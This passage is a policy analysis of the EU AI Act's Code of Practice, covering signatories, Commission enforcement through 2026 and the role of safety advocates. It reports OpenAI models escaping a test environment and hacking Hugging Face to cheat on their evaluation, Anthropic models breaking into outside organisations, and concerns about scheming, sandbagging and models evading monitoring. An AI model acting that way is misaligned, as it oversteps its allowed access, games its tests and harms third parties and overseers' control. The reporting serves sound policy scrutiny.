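Both companies have made voluntary promises in Washington, though Meta was slower than some of its rivals. In June 2026 the White House urged Meta to submit its models for a review that OpenAI and Google had already joined, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that in September Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a White House pledge that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. So Meta doesn't seem to object to outside checks in principle,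 but it may prefer them without a regulator that can impose fines.

### How the Commission has treated them

The Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect more questions, but there is little public evidence that Meta or xAI has received them. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some makers of the most advanced models were among the recipients but would not name them. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

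Virkkunen said that the Commission had left some companies out of the copyright requests because it had been in close contact with them for months. That could favour signatories, which work with the AI Office in a joint taskforce, but she didn't say that it did. Meta and xAI had both published training summaries before the requests went out, although either might have received a request for ignoring informal questions or because of another model.

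The Commission has publicly confirmed questioning only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. In November it asked them for details of recent safety incidents, including their number and how the companies had changed their safeguards. The questions followed incidents that had made headlines around the world, so they don't show that the Commission is stricter with signatories.

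By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings against Meta or xAI under the AI Act. In 2025 it did issue two fines under other EU laws, both unrelated to the Code. It fined Meta €200 million in April under the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition among large platforms, and fined X, the social network that belongs to xAI, €120 million in December under the Digital Services Act.

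### Chinese developers

None of the large Chinese developers signed. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot AI are missing from the Commission's lists of April and September 2026. They do not seem to have explained why.

Some of these companies may not yet have duties for particular models. Maynard found no official summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but notes that the duty to publish one depends on whether Moonshot placed the model on the EU market. It would be hard to argue that a model isn't on that market if Europeans can download it or use it through an app.

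Their absence matters more as their models improve. The AI Accountability Lab cites reports that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, is comparable to the larger American ones. Strong open models from China could also reduce what signatories have to do, because the Code's security commitment exempts a model if a more capable one is already free to download.

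## Whether the signatures proved safety advocates right about the AI Act

The duties that the Code spells out were almost left out of the AI Act in late 2023. The draft law covered foundation models, the term then used for large general-purpose models, until France and Germany turned against including them after lobbying by Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, while Spain led the governments that wanted binding rules. In December 2023 negotiators settled on binding duties, with a code of practice to explain how to meet them.

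People worried about catastrophic risks from AI took part in that fight. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry, pushed for the rules publicly and privately. Supporters wrote open letters and op-eds. The argument became heated, and some articles accused key lobbyists of lying.

The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, took different approaches to advocacy. The institute was willing to cause controversy, and in March 2023 it had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Future Society concentrated on talking to policymakers. An employee of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, later argued that the two approaches had helped each other, because the public debate gave policymakers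 context for their conversations with The Future Society.

When the companies signed in 2025, few advocates seem to have claimed outright that events had proved them right. The AI Futures Project, which wrote a well-known scenario about a reckless race to superhuman AI, came closest. It called the Code "a win for humanity" on its blog, but expected the EU to lose most of its influence at the most dangerous moment. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), considered the Code a big step towards safer AI but worried about enforcement.

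The signatures proved safety advocates right only if leading companies would accept EU rules and stay in the market, advocacy helped bring this about, the Code changes what companies do, and the EU can keep enforcing it. The evidence that companies would accept the rules is much better than the evidence for the other claims.

### Signing and staying

In spring 2025, while the experts were still revising the Code, people in the AI safety community disagreed about whether the companies would sign. In one online discussion, a participant said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already shown they were willing to. Sceptics replied that no company had said so in public. They thought the decision would depend on the US government's attitude and on whether the final text kept unpopular measures such as outside assessment of models. Meta was the only large developer they knew had refused.

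The sceptics were right that Meta would not sign, but they were too pessimistic about the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed even though the final text still included outside evaluation and the US administration had criticised the Code. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that had lobbied against the rules in 2023, also signed.

One participant in the discussion made a gloomier prediction, that strict rules would drive the leading companies out of the EU or make them withhold their newest models there. On this view, Europeans would miss the benefits of AI if it was easy to align (to make it reliably do what people intend), and their laws would fail to protect them from a catastrophe if it was hard. So far no leading company has left, and even Meta put its new model on the EU market.

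However, the signatures were a weak test of the prediction, which was about burdensome rules and an AI race so close to its end that companies would care little about European customers. In 2025 those customers still mattered a great deal, the Code let each company choose its own level of acceptable risk, and nobody could impose a fine for another year.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* predicted in July 2025 that companies would sign because regulators would assume that any company following the Code also complied with the Act. The AI Frontiers article made the same argument and pointed to the EU's earlier code on disinformation, which many platforms had joined. The argument was only partly right, because the Code gives companies less protection than an assumption of compliance would. The disinformation code is also an awkward precedent, since Twitter signed it and then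 left in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

### How much advocacy mattered

Advocacy can hardly explain the signatures, since the companies had good reasons of their own to sign. If advocates made a difference, they made it earlier, by helping to keep a chapter in the Act. Without that chapter, there would have been no Code.

There is little evidence that the chapter survived because of safety advocates. They wanted it, but so did Spain and the European Parliament, and ChatGPT had made it hard for politicians to pass an AI law that ignored the models behind it. One commenter who cited the Act to argue for more public campaigning by AI safety groups conceded that it is difficult to know what any given campaign achieved. The Open Philanthropy employee's account is plausible, but Open Philanthropy funds this kind of work. Better evidence would have to come from the negotiators, who know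 what changed their minds.

Safety researchers' influence is easier to see in the text of the Code. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the work on the Safety and Security chapter, and loss of control, a central worry of the AI safety community, is one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. An employee of a safety organisation that supported the Code wrote in 2025 that almost all the chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers, and that it would, if anything, be easier to argue that AI safety had too much influence in the EU than too little.

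Safety advocates did not get everything they wanted. Another participant in the same discussion complained that the third draft ignored interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The reply was that the Code should specify outcomes, and that interpretability techniques weren't yet good enough to make mandatory. Both people cared about safety, so not every omission should be blamed on industry pressure.

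### What the Code changed

The best evidence that companies signed up to what they already did is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report that an Oxford University institute published the day after the Code came out. The researchers took each safety measure in the Code's third draft and looked for similar material in more than a dozen companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, the reports that companies release with their models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

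That makes it less surprising that so many companies could sign, but it doesn't mean five companies already complied. Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether a passage would satisfy the measure it matched. A company can write that it consults outside experts without giving them the time, access and independence the Code requires. The five may also be different companies from one measure to the next.

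The AI Futures blog and AI Frontiers both list requirements that went beyond existing practice. Neither list is neutral (Papadatos gave feedback on the Code during the drafting), but most of the items are specific enough to check. The table compares some of them with what has since become public.

| Requirement | Practice in mid-2025 | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine all four named risks | No company's policy covered all four; Anthropic's left out manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control | OpenAI's new framework covers all four, but sets no tiers for manipulation |
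| Work out in detail how each risk could lead to harm | No company was known to do this formally for every risk | Little, because the full analysis goes to the AI Office |
| Forecast when models will reach the next risk tier | Companies had no duty to share forecasts with the EU | OpenAI's public framework gives no forecast |
| Report serious incidents within days | Companies mostly decided for themselves | OpenAI notified the EU after its models hacked another company |

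Signatories must also give the AI Office the instructions that steer each new model and the document that describes how it should behave. They must test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, including by looking for signs that it schemes against its developers or deliberately underperforms in tests.

The AI Futures Project had high hopes for the phrase "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code applies to evaluations and several other practices. If one company improves its tests, the AI Office can ask the others to match them. This could gradually raise standards without a new law, but only if the AI Office knows what the best companies do and is prepared to insist on it.

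The clearest public sign of a change is an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU under the AI Act after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also disclosed the hack publicly, so the authorities would have learned of it anyway. The duty to report matters more for incidents that outsiders might never notice, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. The Act would have required OpenAI to report even if it hadn't signed the Code, but the Code adds deadlines for doing so.

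### Whether lobbying weakened the text

Companies were still lobbying over the Code in spring 2025, and Google said it preferred the final version to the early drafts. The safety section shrank from sixteen commitments in the third draft to ten. These facts suggest that the companies got the safety rules softened, but don't establish it. Ten commitments can contain as many duties as sixteen, and Google's remaining complaints were about copyright, approvals and trade secrets.

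A better way to judge is to check whether there was another reason for the provisions that suit companies. For example, the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator tolerates less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. But Papadatos also accepts that the science of AI risk is too young for regulators to set such limits for every danger.

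The rule that lets a company deliver its full Model Report up to three weeks after release also looks like a concession. The AI Futures blog defends it on the grounds that if a late report held up a launch, the company would press its safety team to write something quick and uninformative, whereas a grace period gives the team time to do the work properly. That is a fair point about the quality of the reports, but it is less reassuring if a model proves dangerous in its first three weeks.

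The publication rules, which call for summaries at most, are harder to defend. The AI Futures blog said companies should publish the full documents and justify anything they removed. Even on this point, it didn't blame lobbying for the weaker rules.

### How long EU leverage will last

The AI Futures Project doubts that the Code will bind companies when it matters most. The EU's power over them rests on fines and access to its market, and both depend on companies wanting to sell their best models to Europeans. The Project expects selling the most advanced models to make less commercial sense, because they will become much more expensive to run without being much better at everyday tasks. It also expects that companies will be able to use the same computing power to speed up their own AI research with those models.

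A company that keeps its best model for internal use doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report on it. If the company has little revenue and has staked its future on superhuman AI, a fine of 3% of turnover won't deter it. It could refuse to pay, citing national security, or leave the EU. The EU can't easily threaten to cut off the company's data centres, because Europe has less than 7% of the world's AI computing power, according to the AI Futures blog.

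Some effects might outlast the EU's leverage. A company that has built a safety team, hired outside evaluators and improved its security has little reason to undo all of this once it no longer fears EU enforcement. It will also have written down its forecasts and safeguards, which it could give to the US government in an emergency. But this relies on habit, and a company in a desperate race may drop habits that slow it down.

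The AI Futures Project concluded that only the companies' home governments could fully regulate them, and it wanted the US to copy the best parts of the Code. In July 2025, the Center for AI Safety had suggested nearly the opposite, that passing similar legislation in the US "may no longer be a priority for AI safety" because the companies would very likely comply with the Code.

Later events have weakened that suggestion. The same newsletter reported that the California senator Scott Wiener had just expanded SB 53, an AI safety bill. The state's governor signed it into law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York followed with its own law, the RAISE Act, in December. The AI Futures blog compared SB 53 with the Code while SB 53 was still a bill. It found that, unlike the Code, the bill required AI companies to publish their safety frameworks, and that it gave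 their employees stronger whistleblower protections.

Wiener got an earlier, stricter bill through California's legislature in 2024, before the first draft of the Code existed, so there is little reason to credit the Code with inspiring these laws. The Code and SB 53 probably resemble each other because both build on the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI now uses one framework to comply with both.

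The United States has moved more slowly. The safety pledge the White House agreed with the main developers in September 2026 was only "morally binding". According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, European leaders hope for more now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time.

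### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had few staff when its enforcement powers began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. Three days later, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe the same team. In its first month, the office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright alone, about one for each member of the unit.

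The Commission's first formal requests, on 24 August, also dealt with safety. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. Companies have to answer. If one ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not responding.

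Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also set up a whistleblower channel, a complaint tool and a way for businesses that build on a model to report problems, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. These measures could make up for some of the missing staff by bringing in information that companies would not volunteer.

The incidents that dominated the following months happened just before enforcement began. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

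The Commission's language became sharper on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By early December the Commission did not appear to have used any of those powers.

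In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received formal requests. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) says both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. This suggests that signing the Code does not guarantee lenient treatment. It also modestly supports those who wanted binding rules, because under a purely voluntary system the companies could have declined to provide more.

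However, the case may expose the weakness that the AI Futures Project and Papadatos had warned about. The models did the damage while the companies were testing them, and according to Constantin, lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers testing. The exemption is for work done before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to any model that was already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU could regulate a model's release but not dangerous experiments before it.

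The Commission contacted both companies again in November to ask which parts of the EU the incidents had affected, and about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes. By then it was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted in October.

Some of that pressure came from the advocates. In November 2026 The Future Society, which had worked to get these rules into the Act, joined two other non-profits, CeSIA and Pour Demain, in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also backed it. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

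The letter's main complaint was that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. Companies report how much computing power they used and how their models did in tests, and the AI Office has few ways to check either. The letter's signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check. The Commission already has the legal power to examine models directly, so they were mostly asking for people, equipment and the will to use them.
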